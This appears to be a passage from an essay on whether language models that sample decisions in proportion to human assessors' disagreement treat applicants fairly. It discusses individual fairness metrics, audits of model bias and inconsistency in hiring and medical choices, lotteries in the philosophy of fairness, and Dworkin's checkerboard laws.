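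Laya never changed an answer, but it didn't always treat like cases alike. When the researchers added a single line giving a name, gender, ethnicity or region of origin, between 12% and 24% of its shortlisted candidates dropped out of the top five. Repeating answers exactly guarantees equal treatment only for applications that are word-for-word identical, and real applications always differ. Laya also scored a suitable CV above an unsuitable one only 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. JEV did so 63% of the time, about the same as the language models.

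Other audits from 2026 found the same weakness without repeating any runs. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés and found that the order in which a model sees two candidates affects which one it picks. Scores generally distinguished better-qualified candidates more clearly than pass/fail answers did. The models showed little or no bias based on names, so for these résumés order was a bigger threat to equal treatment than names were.

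An employer could respond by acting only on recommendations that stay the same. Alsayed (2026) tried this in *When AI Should Not Decide*, using job interview answers that were each written in three styles with the same content. If the model's recommendations for the three versions differed, the system withheld all three. Among 216 test answers, this rule withheld 11 recommendations that the system would otherwise have issued, ten of which agreed with the reference decision. The test is weak because a language model wrote the interview answers and AI helped produce the reference decisions, but it illustrates how one stray recommendation can block two sound ones.

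### Variation that follows disagreement and variation that doesn't

The kidney study and the CV audit both measure how often an answer differs from the usual answer to the same case, but they use different names for this statistic.

| Who answered | Task | Answers that differ from the usual one |
|---|---|---|
| People | Choosing between two patients | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Choosing between two patients | 6.2% |
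| Llama 3.3 70B | Choosing between two patients | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Labelling a CV | 5.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Labelling a CV | 1.7% |

Dickerson and colleagues consider 6.2% far too little variation, while Ul Haq and colleagues consider 5.6% enough to raise concerns about fairness. They can both be right, because the amount of variation doesn't show whether it occurs on the cases where people disagree.

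Suppose the hardship fund receives two kinds of application. Assessors split evenly on the first kind and would all accept the second. Model A accepts the first kind on half its runs and always accepts the second. Model B always accepts the first kind and accepts the second on half its runs. An audit that only repeats runs can't distinguish the models, because each departs from its usual answer 25% of the time, averaged across the two kinds. But Model A matches the assessors' acceptance rates exactly, while Model B's rates are off by 0.5 on both kinds, and it rejects half of the applicants whom every assessor would accept.

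Run-to-run variation therefore counts as calibrated spread only if a model's acceptance rate on each case follows the human rate on that case. If the second model's rates don't, the model neither represents the assessors nor treats identical applicants alike.

Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly failed to match human disagreement or repeat its own decisions on one of the kidney choices. Both patients were 55 and drank the same amount, but one had two dependants and the other had none. Most people favour the patient with dependants in such pairs. The model chose the patient without dependants in 65% of its runs, at least 15 percentage points away from the human split. At that rate, two runs would disagree about 46% of the time. A model that always chose the patient with dependants would have been perfectly consistent and would have agreed with the majority.

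Some of the variation seems to reflect how hard the case is, rather than being arbitrary. DeepSeek-R1 always made the same choice between an 18-year-old and a 55-year-old who were otherwise alike. Its choices split 35/65 between a 32-year-old with two dependants and an 18-year-old with none, which is a harder choice for anybody. In the hiring audit, labels are most likely to flip for CVs that score near the threshold, which are borderline cases for the model. Whether recruiters would find the same CVs borderline is unknown, because the 572 CVs come with no human decisions.

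None of these studies tests whether a model's decisions vary more on applications where human assessors disagree more. The hiring audit repeated its runs but had no measure of human disagreement to compare them with. The kidney and Reddit studies have human answers and repeated model answers to the same cases, but their cases aren't applications. The pairs of patients taken from Boerstler and colleagues' study also have repeated answers from the same people. A full test for the hardship fund would need many assessors to judge each application at least twice, to distinguish lasting disagreement between assessors from individual assessors changing their answers. It would also need many model runs on each application and on copies with the name and wording changed.

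## Can individual fairness be defined over chances?

Dwork and colleagues define individual fairness as a condition on chances. An assessor whose answers vary between runs can give everyone in the same position the same chance of a grant, even though it cannot give them all the same decision. The definition also covers fixed rules, because an applicant who always gets a grant has a chance of 1.

### The definition, symbol by symbol

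A classifier M is individually fair if, for every two people x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hardship fund |
|---|---|---|
| V | The set of people to classify, including x and y | The applicants |
| A | The set of possible outcomes | Grant or refusal |
| Δ(A) | All the probability distributions over those outcomes | Every acceptance rate from 0 to 1 |
| M | A mapping from V to Δ(A) | The model assessor |
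| Mx | The distribution that M gives to person x | x's chance of a grant |
| D | A distance between two distributions | The gap between two applicants' chances |
| d | A metric of how much two people differ for this task | How far apart two applicants are in need |

Dwork and colleagues call this a Lipschitz condition, meaning that it limits how fast one quantity can change as another does. When there are two outcomes and D is total variation distance, the left-hand side is the difference between the two chances. Two applicants at distance 0.05 may have chances of 0.60 and 0.64, but not 0.60 and 0.70.

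Fleisher's *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants from the same high school have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. Wealth shouldn't affect admission, so the metric leaves it out and puts the two applicants about 0.01 apart. An algorithm that gives one a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7 breaks the condition, because the gap of 0.2 is about twenty times the limit.

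Total variation distance works only if the metric is scaled to match it, so that similar people are close to 0 apart and very different people are close to 1 apart. Dwork and colleagues note this weakness and suggest a possible alternative, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's probabilities of any outcome. The two measures can differ widely when success is rare. Chances of 1% and 2% are only 0.01 apart in total variation distance, but 0.69 apart by the alternative measure, because one applicant is twice as likely to succeed as the other.

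Many rules satisfy the condition, including any rule that gives everybody the same chance. Dwork and colleagues choose among them by minimizing a loss function, which the organization supplies to measure how bad each outcome is for each person. A fund that wanted a calibrated spread could instead minimize the distance from the human acceptance rates, matching them as closely as individual fairness allows.

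### Why a fixed rule has to jump

Suppose 101 applicants are ordered by rent arrears, from nothing to £1,000 in steps of £10, and the metric puts each applicant 0.01 from the next. A fixed rule that refuses the first applicant and pays the last must switch somewhere, so two neighbours will have chances of 0 and 1 of getting a grant. A random rule can avoid this jump by raising the chance by one percentage point at each step.

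*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues) states the general result that if cases vary continuously, the only fixed yes/no rules that satisfy the condition give everyone the same answer.

Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove a version for people who can improve their scores through effort. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and people find it worthwhile to gain up to 5 points. Someone on 45 makes the effort and passes, while someone on 44.9 would need 5.1 points, so does nothing and fails. The jump in outcomes has moved from 50 to 45, and effort now jumps there too, since one neighbour makes the maximum effort and the other makes none.

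Zuo and Khalili propose a random pass mark, with a limit on how much probability falls in any small range of scores. If the mark is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60, one extra point raises a person's chance of passing by at most 5 percentage points. Randomizing can reduce accuracy, because a random mark's error rate is an average of the error rates of fixed marks and so can't be lower than that of the best one. The procedure also draws a new mark for each person, so two people with the same score can get opposite results.

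Applying a cutoff to a model's smooth probabilities can also reintroduce the jump. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite American consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 styles, instructing them to keep every fact. Three systems then chose a remedy for each version. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time.

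Jev, one of the systems, returns a probability for each remedy, and its scores varied less between versions than the other systems' labels did. But when Priest used a cutoff to convert the scores into decisions, the decisions disagreed almost as often as those labels. Some rewrites may have changed the facts. Two other language models checked a sample, and one flagged material changes in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%. The instability remained among rewrites that neither model had flagged.

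Lowering a model's temperature has a similar effect. If two applicants have chances of 0.51 and 0.49 at a temperature of 1, their chances become 0.60 and 0.40 at a temperature of 0.1, and approach 1 and 0 as the temperature approaches 0. An operator who lowers the temperature to make decisions repeatable can therefore widen the gap between similar applicants' chances.

But not every jump is unfair. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a distance-based rule for treating like cases alike would forbid sharp legal cutoffs, such as a minimum driving age. Few people would prefer a licence lottery in which the odds of winning rose with each month of age. A regulator could keep the age limit by assigning a large distance between people on either side of it, but the metric would then be based on the rule it is supposed to test.

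### When human acceptance rates jump

If two applications contain the same relevant facts and human assessors ignore everything else, a model with a calibrated spread accepts both at the same rate, which satisfies individual fairness under any metric. If assessors respond to something irrelevant, such as a foreign name, the model reproduces the resulting difference in acceptance rates and violates individual fairness.

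When applicants are similar but not identical, a model that matches human rates meets the condition only if those rates change gradually enough. Suppose 45% of assessors would pay someone who owes £990 and 60% would pay someone who owes £1,000, because a four-figure debt looks more serious. If the metric allows a gap of only 0.01 between these two applicants, a model that matches the human rates breaks the condition, because its gap is 0.15.

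Real decisions sometimes change abruptly at round numbers. *Age-Based Left-Digit Bias in the Treatment of Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* (Luo, Ozed-Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,718 American cancer patients aged 79 with 2,586 aged 80. Among the 79-year-olds, 50.3% had chemotherapy, compared with 45.1% of the 80-year-olds. The share who had no treatment was 35% at age 78, 37% at 79, 41% at 80 and 43% at 81, with the largest increase at 80.

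The evidence for a jump at age 80 is suggestive. One statistical test found a significant drop in chemotherapy of 4.7 percentage points, but a test with weaker assumptions did not find a significant drop (p = 0.09). Patients' choices also affected who got chemotherapy, since 18% of the 80-year-olds refused it, compared with 14% of the 79-year-olds. The researchers found no jump at 60 or 70.

Whether a jump appears may depend on how well the decision-maker knows the case. Shurtz (2022), in *Heuristic thinking in the workplace*, found no jump at round-number birthdays when Israeli family doctors had clear information about a patient. The doctors were more likely to order basic tests just after such a birthday when they saw unfamiliar patients who wanted immediate care. *Left-digit bias in out-hospital cardiac arrest* examined 384,200 cardiac arrests witnessed by relatives in Japan and found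 no jump at ages 60, 70, 80 or 90 in how often the relatives attempted resuscitation.

Where human rates jump, a model must match them less accurately to satisfy the condition. Suppose the metric allows a gap of one percentage point between patients aged 79 and 80. The human gap is 5.2 points, so the model's two rates must differ from the human ones by at least 4.2 points in total. Rates of 48.2% and 47.2% would satisfy the condition. The loss of accuracy is modest, and the change may be an improvement if the human jump was a mistake.

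### How often identical applicants get different answers

An assessor can pass the test and still often make different decisions about applicants with the same chance of a grant. If the assessor draws separately for two applicants who each have a chance p, each has probability p(1 − p) of being the only one to get a grant, so the decisions differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is 48% at p = 0.6, peaks at 50% at p = 0.5, and falls to 18% at p = 0.9.

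The formula equals twice the variance of the decision, counting a grant as 1 and a refusal as 0. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) gives the equivalent result for one person who faces two models trained in the same way but with different random seeds. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also bases its measure of how arbitrary a decision is on the variance between models' predictions.

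Bringing two applicants' chances closer together hardly affects how often separate draws give them different decisions. With chances of 0.60 and 0.59, the decisions differ 48.2% of the time. Whether the applicants share a draw matters much more. Suppose the fund picks one random number between 0 and 1 and pays each applicant whose chance exceeds it. Their decisions then differ only when the number falls between 0.59 and 0.60, which happens 1% of the time.

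The definition can't distinguish these two procedures, because each applicant's own chance is the same in both. *Fairness Under Composition* writes a classifier's output as C(u, r), where u is the person and r stands for the random bits, and its fairness condition compares averages over r. The condition doesn't specify whether two people should face the same r.

There is a similar gap between fair chances and fair results in research on dividing goods. In *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026), items arrive one at a time and each must be given to someone immediately. Giving every item to a person picked at random is perfectly fair ex ante, although one person could end up with everything. The paper also proves that if a random rule can guarantee a level of fairness in every possible result, some non-random rule can too, so randomness doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

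### Equal chances, the same decision and a matching share

For its 1,000 identical applications, the fund might want three things:

- **Equal chances:** every applicant has the human acceptance rate, p, as their chance of a grant.
- **The same decision:** either all the applicants get a grant or none do.
- **A matching share:** the proportion who actually get a grant is close to p.

These can't all hold when p lies strictly between 0 and 1, if "close" means closer than both p and 1 − p. The proof takes two lines:

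If everyone gets the same decision, the share who get a grant is either 0 or 1. This differs from p by p or 1 − p, so it is not close to p.

At p = 0.6 the share misses by at least 0.4, however many people apply.

| Method, with p = 0.6 | Equal chances of 0.6 | The same decision | A matching share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for the whole pile | Yes | Yes | No: 1,000 grants or none |
| A separate draw for each applicant | Yes | No | Yes: about 600 grants |
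| A lottery for exactly 600 grants | Yes | No | Yes: 600 grants |
| Grants for the first 600 surnames in the alphabet | No | No | Yes: 600 grants |
| Grants for everyone | No | Yes | No: 1,000 grants |

Equal chances are compatible with either giving everyone the same decision or matching the human share. Those two aims conflict with each other unless assessors are unanimous or nearly so. If 97% of assessors would accept, paying everyone misses the human share by only 3 percentage points.

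A single draw for the whole pile matches the human rate on average. Over many such piles the fund would pay 60% of applicants, but in any one pile it would pay either all of them or none. The standard deviation of the number of grants is about 490 with a single draw and 15 with separate draws.

The fund also cannot avoid unequal decisions by changing how it chooses its 600 recipients. The 1,000 applicants form 499,500 possible pairs, and in 600 × 400 = 240,000 of them, or 48%, one person gets a grant and the other doesn't. This percentage is the same whether the fund used a lottery, the alphabet or separate draws that happened to produce 600 grants. When cases are identical, any method that matches the share p produces disagreement at the rate of 2p(1 − p).

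### Who decides what counts as similar

Fleisher argues that similar treatment is at best a necessary condition for fairness. A system that advises a college to reject every applicant treats them all alike, and so does one that raises everybody's estimated risk of reoffending by the same unjustified amount. A model calibrated to the spread of assessors' decisions would not reject every application that 60% of them would accept. But if the assessors are all too harsh, the model will be too.

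Fleisher also objects that the definition is circular, because whoever builds the metric must already know which differences it is fair to count. He compares two university admissions models. One favours white applicants because racism on campus makes black students less likely to succeed. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to correct for unequal access to preparation. Each model satisfies the condition under a suitable metric, so distinguishing between them requires a moral judgement about when race may count.

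This is a good reason not to treat the formula as a definition of fairness, but the formula can still be useful. As Fleisher acknowledges, a metric can represent moral judgements that people have already made, and they can then use the condition to find decisions that conflict with those judgements. The fund has settled that names don't count and arrears do, so it can learn something from finding that its model accepts one name with probability 0.63 and another with probability 0.56.

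Who makes those judgements matters more when a model copies people. Some researchers try to learn the metric by asking people which applicants are alike. Fleisher warns that pooling many answers cancels out random errors but not a shared prejudice. Suppose the fund's caseworkers distrust foreign names, and the fund takes both its acceptance rates and its metric from them. They would accept applicants with such names less often and rate them as less similar to the rest, so the lower acceptance rate could pass the test. The fund should therefore get its metric from people whose decisions the model does not copy.

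Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. Bridget and Claire have equal grades and test scores, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science prizes. An admissions committee can't choose between them. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points. The committee still can't choose between her and Bridget, although it would clearly prefer Claire with the new score to Claire with the old one. Fleisher infers that Bridget is at a distance of about 0 from both versions of Claire, while the two versions are noticeably further apart. No metric allows this, because the distance between two points can't exceed the sum of their distances from a third.

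The inference is open to question, because two applicants can be hard to choose between without being similar. A committee could say that Bridget and Claire are far apart. That would remove the contradiction but also most of the protection, since the condition hardly limits how differently a college may treat people who are far apart. The same problem arises when the hardship fund compares a single person in heavy debt with a parent of three who owes little. Assessors are likely to disagree about such a pair, and the metric would hardly limit how differently the fund may treat them.

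### Can unequal chances leave evidence?

Ben-David and colleagues propose that any breach of individual fairness should be provable from finite evidence. The treatment of some small set of people must be enough to show that the rule is unfair, however it treats everyone else. A rejected student has such evidence if a friend with lower grades was admitted. Statistical parity fails this requirement because adding more people can always turn an unfair result into a fair one.

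In principle, a definition over chances meets the requirement with just two people. Ben-David and colleagues represent a random yes/no rule by each person's probability of a yes, so Fleisher's two college applicants, at 0.9 and 0.7, are proof by themselves. But applicants see only decisions, not these chances. With separate draws, both get in 63% of the time, only the one with the higher chance gets in 27% of the time, only the other gets in 7% of the time, and neither gets in 3% of the time. Two applicants with equal chances could produce any of these results. The same is true of larger groups, so no number of decision letters can prove that the chances were unequal.

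Repeated runs can provide strong evidence of a breach. After about 33 runs on each of Fleisher's applicants, the expected gap would be two standard errors above the permitted 0.01. Smaller breaches take far more runs to detect. If two applicants with the same facts had chances of 0.61 and 0.59, an auditor would need around 4,800 runs on each to detect the difference. The fund or a regulator with access to the model could do this, but an applicant who has only one letter could not.

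An auditor also can't test every pair of people. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that even writing down the metric may be infeasible for a large population, and that no method relying on samples can guarantee the condition for everyone.

Outcome consistency is much easier to enforce. If two people in the same position compare their letters and find different decisions, the letters are proof of a breach. But the simplest way to correct a breach may help nobody. Ben-David and colleagues describe a group of similar people of whom only one gets the good outcome. Everyone else has a complaint, and reversing the one favourable decision would resolve every complaint.

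They also want a fairness test to identify who was mistreated. Dwork and colleagues' condition does not, because it limits the gap between two people regardless of who is treated better. If we add that a grant is better than a refusal, then a test of decisions identifies the refused applicant as the one mistreated, and a test of chances identifies the applicant with the lower chance. In Fleisher's example, that applicant gets in and the other is refused 7% of the time.

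## Is an equal chance equal treatment?

Sampling at 60% gives every applicant to the hardship fund the same chance of a grant but not the same decision. Whether the fund has wronged the people it refuses depends on what "treat like cases alike" requires. Some legal scholars think the principle requires only that the fund follow its own rules.

### What the principle adds to the rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divided the idea of justice into a constant part, the precept to treat like cases alike and different cases differently, and a varying part, the standard for deciding which likenesses matter. He thought the precept was an empty form without such a standard. The fund's policy supplies one by making rent arrears relevant and names irrelevant.

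In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), Westen argues that the precept to treat like cases alike is superfluous once we have a standard for which cases are alike. Suppose a fund's policy is to pay anyone more than two months behind on rent. Anna and Ben are both three months behind, and the fund pays Anna but refuses Ben. Ben can complain that he qualified for a grant without mentioning Anna. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, reports Westen's view that statements about equality reduce to simpler statements about rights. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, agrees that the precept is close to a useless tautology unless someone supplies a standard of likeness.

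The argument works well when the policy settles Ben's case. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, accepts that the principle adds nothing in such cases, and looks at decisions that the relevant reasons leave open. Suppose any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be proper for an armed robbery. One court gives a robber 10 years, and another court gives 12 for a robbery that is the same in every relevant respect. Because 12 years is a proper sentence in itself, the second robber can complain only that someone just like him got 10.

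That complaint relies on a premise that Westen's argument doesn't address. In *Equality Revisited*, Peters agrees that the traditional principle is a tautology, but identifies a different one that isn't: the treatment one person receives is itself a reason to treat another person in a particular way. Johnson and Jordan (2025) also reject the charge of emptiness in *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, concluding that the principle, stated formally, decides more cases than most of us would want.

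Many of the applications on which the fund's assessors disagree may resemble the robbery case. Marmor says vague concepts can leave a decision open, as can values with no common scale, and "serious hardship" is vague. An assessor who pays and one who refuses might both be applying the policy properly. If so, neither of the model's answers is a mistake, and the refused applicant has only the same complaint as the second robber.

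Marmor doesn't think that complaint is decisive. Uniform decisions reassure people that prejudice played no part and make the law easier to predict, but they also make it rigid. Courts can learn from trying different answers, and a variety of rulings may better serve people with different preferences. He also doubts that the principle would restrain a prejudiced judge, who can always find some difference between two cases. He thinks published reasons and appeals are better safeguards.

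His argument for variety applies poorly to the fund. Trying different answers is useful only if somebody compares the results, as he notes, and sampling doesn't include that step. His preferred safeguards also fail, because the fund can't give a reason why Ben lost the draw and Anna didn't, so it can't allay a suspicion of prejudice.

### Diamond's coin toss

In some situations, though, a random choice seems clearly better than a deliberate one. The best-known example comes from the economist Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total welfare. Piller sets out the dispute in *Treating Broome Fairly*.

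Harsanyi assumed that society should rank uncertain options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose two people, A and B, would benefit equally from one indivisible good, and that either of them getting it has value v. Giving it to A is worth v, and tossing a coin for it is worth ½v + ½v, which is also v. Harsanyi's assumption therefore implies that society should be indifferent between giving the good to A and tossing a coin.

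Diamond objected that most people aren't indifferent. The toss seems fairer because it gives B a chance. Yet either way, one person ends up with the good and the other with nothing, so the toss has no advantage ex post. Its advantage is only ex ante, when the chances are ½ and ½ instead of 1 and 0.

The sampling assessor also does better on this comparison than the one that pays the first 600 applicants in alphabetical order of surname, which gives an applicant called Young no chance.

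But Diamond's example doesn't show that equal chances are all that fairness requires, because it includes only one good. If there were two, nobody would think it fair to toss a coin for the first and throw the second away.

### Why a lottery is only partly fair

The philosopher John Broome developed a theory that explains both reactions. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), Broome asks when fairness requires a random choice among candidates for a good that not all of them can have. *Fairness* (1990) bases the answer on claims. A claim is a reason for giving someone a good that is also a duty owed to that person. A tenant who qualifies under the fund's policy has a claim to a grant. If paying her would also please a donor, that is another reason to pay her, but it isn't a claim of hers.

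According to Broome, claims should be satisfied, and they should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. Only the second requirement is one of fairness, so fairness always depends on how people are treated relative to each other. If people with equal claims all get the same amount, their treatment is perfectly fair, even if they all get nothing.

As Piller stresses, Broome doesn't offer fairness as the whole of morality, so calling it perfectly fair to give nobody anything is less perverse than it may sound. If a doctor can treat all her patients or none, the two options are equally fair, but she should obviously treat them all.

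Now suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney:

| What the hospital does | Equal chances | Equal results | Somebody benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it to neither | Yes | Yes | No |
| Holds a lottery | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives it to patient A | No | No | Yes |

The lottery is fairer than simply giving the kidney to patient A, but less fair than wasting it. The lottery is still usually the right choice, because the benefit to the winner outweighs the remaining unfairness. Piller imagines an exception, in which children want different Sunday outings and would rather stay at home than see a sibling win the draw.

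On the rival "fair-share" view, an equal chance is fully equal treatment. A lottery divides an indivisible good into equal probabilities, as a knife divides a cake. With G goods and P people, each person's share is a G/P chance of getting one. Piller objects that cutting a cake in half leaves nothing over, while giving two people half a chance each leaves a whole cake that one of them will get. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to grants.

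Broome encouraged some confusion by writing that a chance gives each candidate "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Several critics took him to mean that a chance of a kidney is a substitute for a kidney. On Piller's reading, the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness but does nothing to satisfy the loser's claim.

### Chances in proportion to claims

When claims differ in strength, Broome recommends a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have better chances. Segal (2004), in *Fair Bias*, turns this into a formula by measuring a claim by the benefit the person would receive. If the two benefits are u and v, the first person's chance is

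p = u / (u + v)

With benefits of 30 and 15, the chances are 2/3 and 1/3.

Segal's medical example shows most clearly how a weighted lottery can lose lives. A single dose of medicine would save one patient with probability 1/2 or another with probability 1/4. The weighted lottery again gives them chances of 2/3 and 1/3 of getting the dose, so they survive with probabilities of 1/3 and 1/12, and the lottery saves 5/12 of a life on average. Always treating the first patient would save 6/12. The lottery gives the second patient some chance, but it leads to an average of one additional death in every twelve such cases.

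The philosopher Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries highly implausible. Suppose you need a medicine to save your life, and I need it to save my little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery would give me roughly one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine, and you would die if I won. Hooker thinks it is completely fair to give the medicine to the person with the stronger claim.

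Piller replies that the example mixes fairness with the size of the benefit, and offers one that doesn't. Two people finish a job early, but only one of them can go home. If one did far more of the work, it would be unfair if a weighted lottery let the other go home. But if one did only slightly more, a lottery at nearly equal odds seems better than giving that person the whole reward. Hooker's rule doesn't allow such a lottery, because it favours the stronger claim however small the difference.

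Piller argues that Broome's theory is consistent with both judgements because fairness, on that theory, depends on results as well as chances. When claims are very unequal, a win for the weaker claim would be so unfair that it is fairer to skip the lottery. This defends the theory against Hooker's example but makes it less definite, since the theory has no formula for how unequal claims must be before a lottery stops being appropriate.

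### When the fund can pay everyone

Broome's argument for lotteries assumes that there isn't enough of the good for everyone. But the hardship fund has no limit on grants, so it could pay all 1,000 applicants, who have equal claims.

On Broome's theory, paying everyone and paying no one would both be perfectly fair, and paying 600 people chosen by chance would be less fair. One of the uniform decisions is better than sampling whether or not the applicants have good claims. If they do, paying everyone also satisfies the roughly 400 claims that sampling would leave unsatisfied. If they don't, paying no one saves the money that sampling would spend on grants to 600 people who shouldn't get them.

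The fund might answer that it doesn't know which is true, and that sampling is a hedge. Suppose it takes the assessors' split as a 60% probability that the claims are good, and each payment gains 1 if the claim is good and loses 1 if it is bad. The average payment is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so paying everyone is worth 200 on average and sampling is worth 120. But if the claims are bad, paying everyone loses 1,000 and sampling loses only about 600, so a cautious fund could prefer sampling.

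Money can be divided, though, so the fund could get the same protection by paying every applicant 60% of a grant, which would cost the same and treat them all alike. The forced choice rules this out only because the form has no box for a partial grant, and the fund could add one. Partial payment would fail where only the full sum helps, for example if a landlord will stop an eviction only when the tenant clears the whole debt.

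The share of assessors who would accept a claim doesn't measure its strength, so a defender of sampling can't argue that a 60% acceptance rate shows a claim of strength 0.6, which deserves a 60% chance. Assessors might all accept a tenant who only just meets a clear rule, but split evenly over a family in much worse trouble whose case depends on a vague rule. Even if the acceptance rate did measure strength, Broome's rule concerns how claimants are treated relative to one another. The 1,000 claims are equally strong, so the rule requires equal satisfaction, which the fund can provide without a lottery.

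Broome's lottery decides which of several people with good claims will go without, whereas calibrated sampling, which gives each answer as often as people do, uses chance to decide whether a claim is good. It therefore gives different answers to identical claims. Defending sampling as fair treatment requires an argument other than Broome's, perhaps that people who disagree about the answer are each entitled to a share of the decisions.

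### When the budget is limited

If all 1,000 applicants qualify but the fund has money for only 300 grants, Broome's argument applies directly, and the fund should hold a lottery that gives each applicant a 30% chance. That chance is the number of grants divided by the number of qualified applicants, so it doesn't depend on whether 60% or 95% of assessors would accept the application. A model that accepted each application with 60% probability would approve about 600 grants, twice as many as the fund could pay for.

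With a budget of 600 grants, the fair chance would be 60%, which would match the human rate only by coincidence. The fund would still need a lottery for exactly 600 grants, because separate draws could exceed the budget.

The fund would also need to separate two decisions that sampling combines. It should first decide whether applicants in these circumstances qualify, giving all of them the same answer, and then draw lots among those who qualify. The fund could then truthfully tell an applicant who lost the draw that the application was as good as the winners' and that the money ran out. If a model sampled the verdicts instead, the fund would tell the same person that the application had failed.

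Weighted lotteries become relevant when qualified applicants have unequal claims. Suppose 200 people qualify for 100 grants, and half of them have claims three times as strong as the others'. Giving the two groups chances of 75% and 25% would match that ratio and use exactly 100 grants. Hooker would give all 100 to the people with the stronger claims. Human judgement could help set the weights, but the fund would have to ask assessors how strong each claim is. Acceptance rates of 90% and 30% have the same ratio, but they show only what share of assessors would say yes.

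### Do people accept decisions by chance?

Two American court cases described in *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) suggest that the law draws a similar line. In a case about people thrown out of an overcrowded lifeboat in 1841, the judge held the accused guilty because he hadn't chosen the victims by lot. Everyone in the boat had an equal claim to a place. In the other case, a New York judge tossed a coin to decide whether an offender should serve 20 or 30 days in jail. He was censured for the method, though his critics didn't call either sentence wrong.

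Keren and Teigen also ran ten experiments on public attitudes, mostly with Dutch students. In the first, a crash has critically injured a woman of 69 and a man of 32, and the hospital has one intensive-care place. The crash was the man's fault, but he has more years to live. The researchers asked one group whether the reasons for saving either person were stronger or equally strong. They asked another group what to do, with a coin toss as one of the options. Later experiments repeated this with other choices:

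| Choice | Reasons equally strong | Would toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Which crash victim to save | 59% | 17% |
| The same, in a later repeat | 61% | 23% |
| The same, when two doctors strongly disagree | 72% | 48% |
| Which of two patients gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name comes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether to go to a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

Each percentage comes from a group of 48 to 81 people. In the life-and-death medical cases, many more people found the reasons equal than would toss a coin. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant for the order of authors' names, and it disappeared for the concert. A benefit that might prevent an eviction is presumably more like the medical cases than the concert.

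The third row is the most relevant to the fund, whose assessors also disagree. Support for the coin rose from 23% to 48% when participants were told that the two doctors were strong-minded about their opposing views. So open disagreement among experts makes chance more acceptable, but about half the participants still preferred to pick a patient. In this story, only one of the two patients could be saved.

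Another experiment replaced the man and the older woman with two middle-aged women, leaving no reason to prefer either. People who saw only this version rated the acceptability of a coin toss at 3.0 out of 10, against 3.3 for the original. The candidates' similarity mattered only to people who had just rated the other version. They rated the toss 5.5 for the two women and 1.7 for the original pair. An applicant who sees only her own refusal is in the same position as the people who saw one version.

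Wording made a large difference. In the crash story, 30% chose the third option when it was to toss a coin, 67% when it was to "use a random device", and 78% when it was to give both victims an equal chance, although all three describe the same odds. People evidently like the principle of equal chances much more than the procedures that provide them. So even if the public endorsed "equal chances" for grant applicants in a survey, that wouldn't show that it accepts a model that draws its answers at random.

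People become more willing to use chance when they fear bias. In a version of the kidney story where the doctor discovers that one of the patients is a distant relative, the average rating for a coin toss rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10. But sampling from a model wouldn't give applicants the same protection as a coin toss, which doesn't depend on who the patients are. If the model's acceptance rate depends on names, sampling from it still favours some applicants.

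All the medical experiments and most of the other evidence involve a shortage. An exception is an unpublished experiment that Keren and Teigen mention without giving figures, in which a doctor can't decide between two treatments for one cancer patient and tosses a coin. Nobody else is competing for either treatment, so chance only settles what the right answer is, as it does when a model samples a verdict on a grant that the fund could afford to pay. The participants still strongly disliked the coin toss. Concern about fairness between patients can't explain their reaction, and Keren and Teigen think people expect important decisions to rest on reasons.

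## May one authority split its decisions in proportion to opinion?

A defender of sampling could appeal to fairness between assessors instead of between applicants, and argue that each side deserves a share of the hardship fund's decisions in proportion to its numbers. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered and rejected a similar idea for legislatures in *Law's Empire* (1986).

### Checkerboard laws

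Suppose the British disagree about whether abortion is wrong. Dworkin asks why Parliament shouldn't make it a crime for women born in even years and leave it legal for women born in odd years. Each camp would get about half of what it wants. He also gives the example of a state that bans racial discrimination on buses but permits it in restaurants. He calls such measures checkerboard laws.

Dworkin thinks most people would reject these laws, even as a way of settling a bitter dispute. They accept arbitrary lines on some subjects. For example, a city may ban parking on alternate sides of a street on alternate days, or allow shops in one district and not in the next. They object when the law does this on a matter of principle, such as what rights somebody has.

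That objection is hard to explain. Dworkin separates justice, which concerns whether decisions are right, from fairness, which concerns whether the decision procedure distributes political power properly. Fairness seems to favour the checkerboard, because majority rule lets 51% of voters decide all of abortion law, while a checkerboard gives the other 49% influence in proportion to their numbers.

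Justice doesn't explain the objection either. Someone who believes that abortion is murder should prefer a law that prevents half the murders to one that prevents none. Dworkin compares this to rescuing a tyrant's prisoners. We should save the ones we can, even if only luck decides which. One reply is that checkerboard laws are unjust because they treat like cases differently. Dworkin thinks this is close to the truth, but it doesn't show why a partial remedy should be worse than none. Yet he believes many people would rank the checkerboard below both uniform laws, including the one they oppose.

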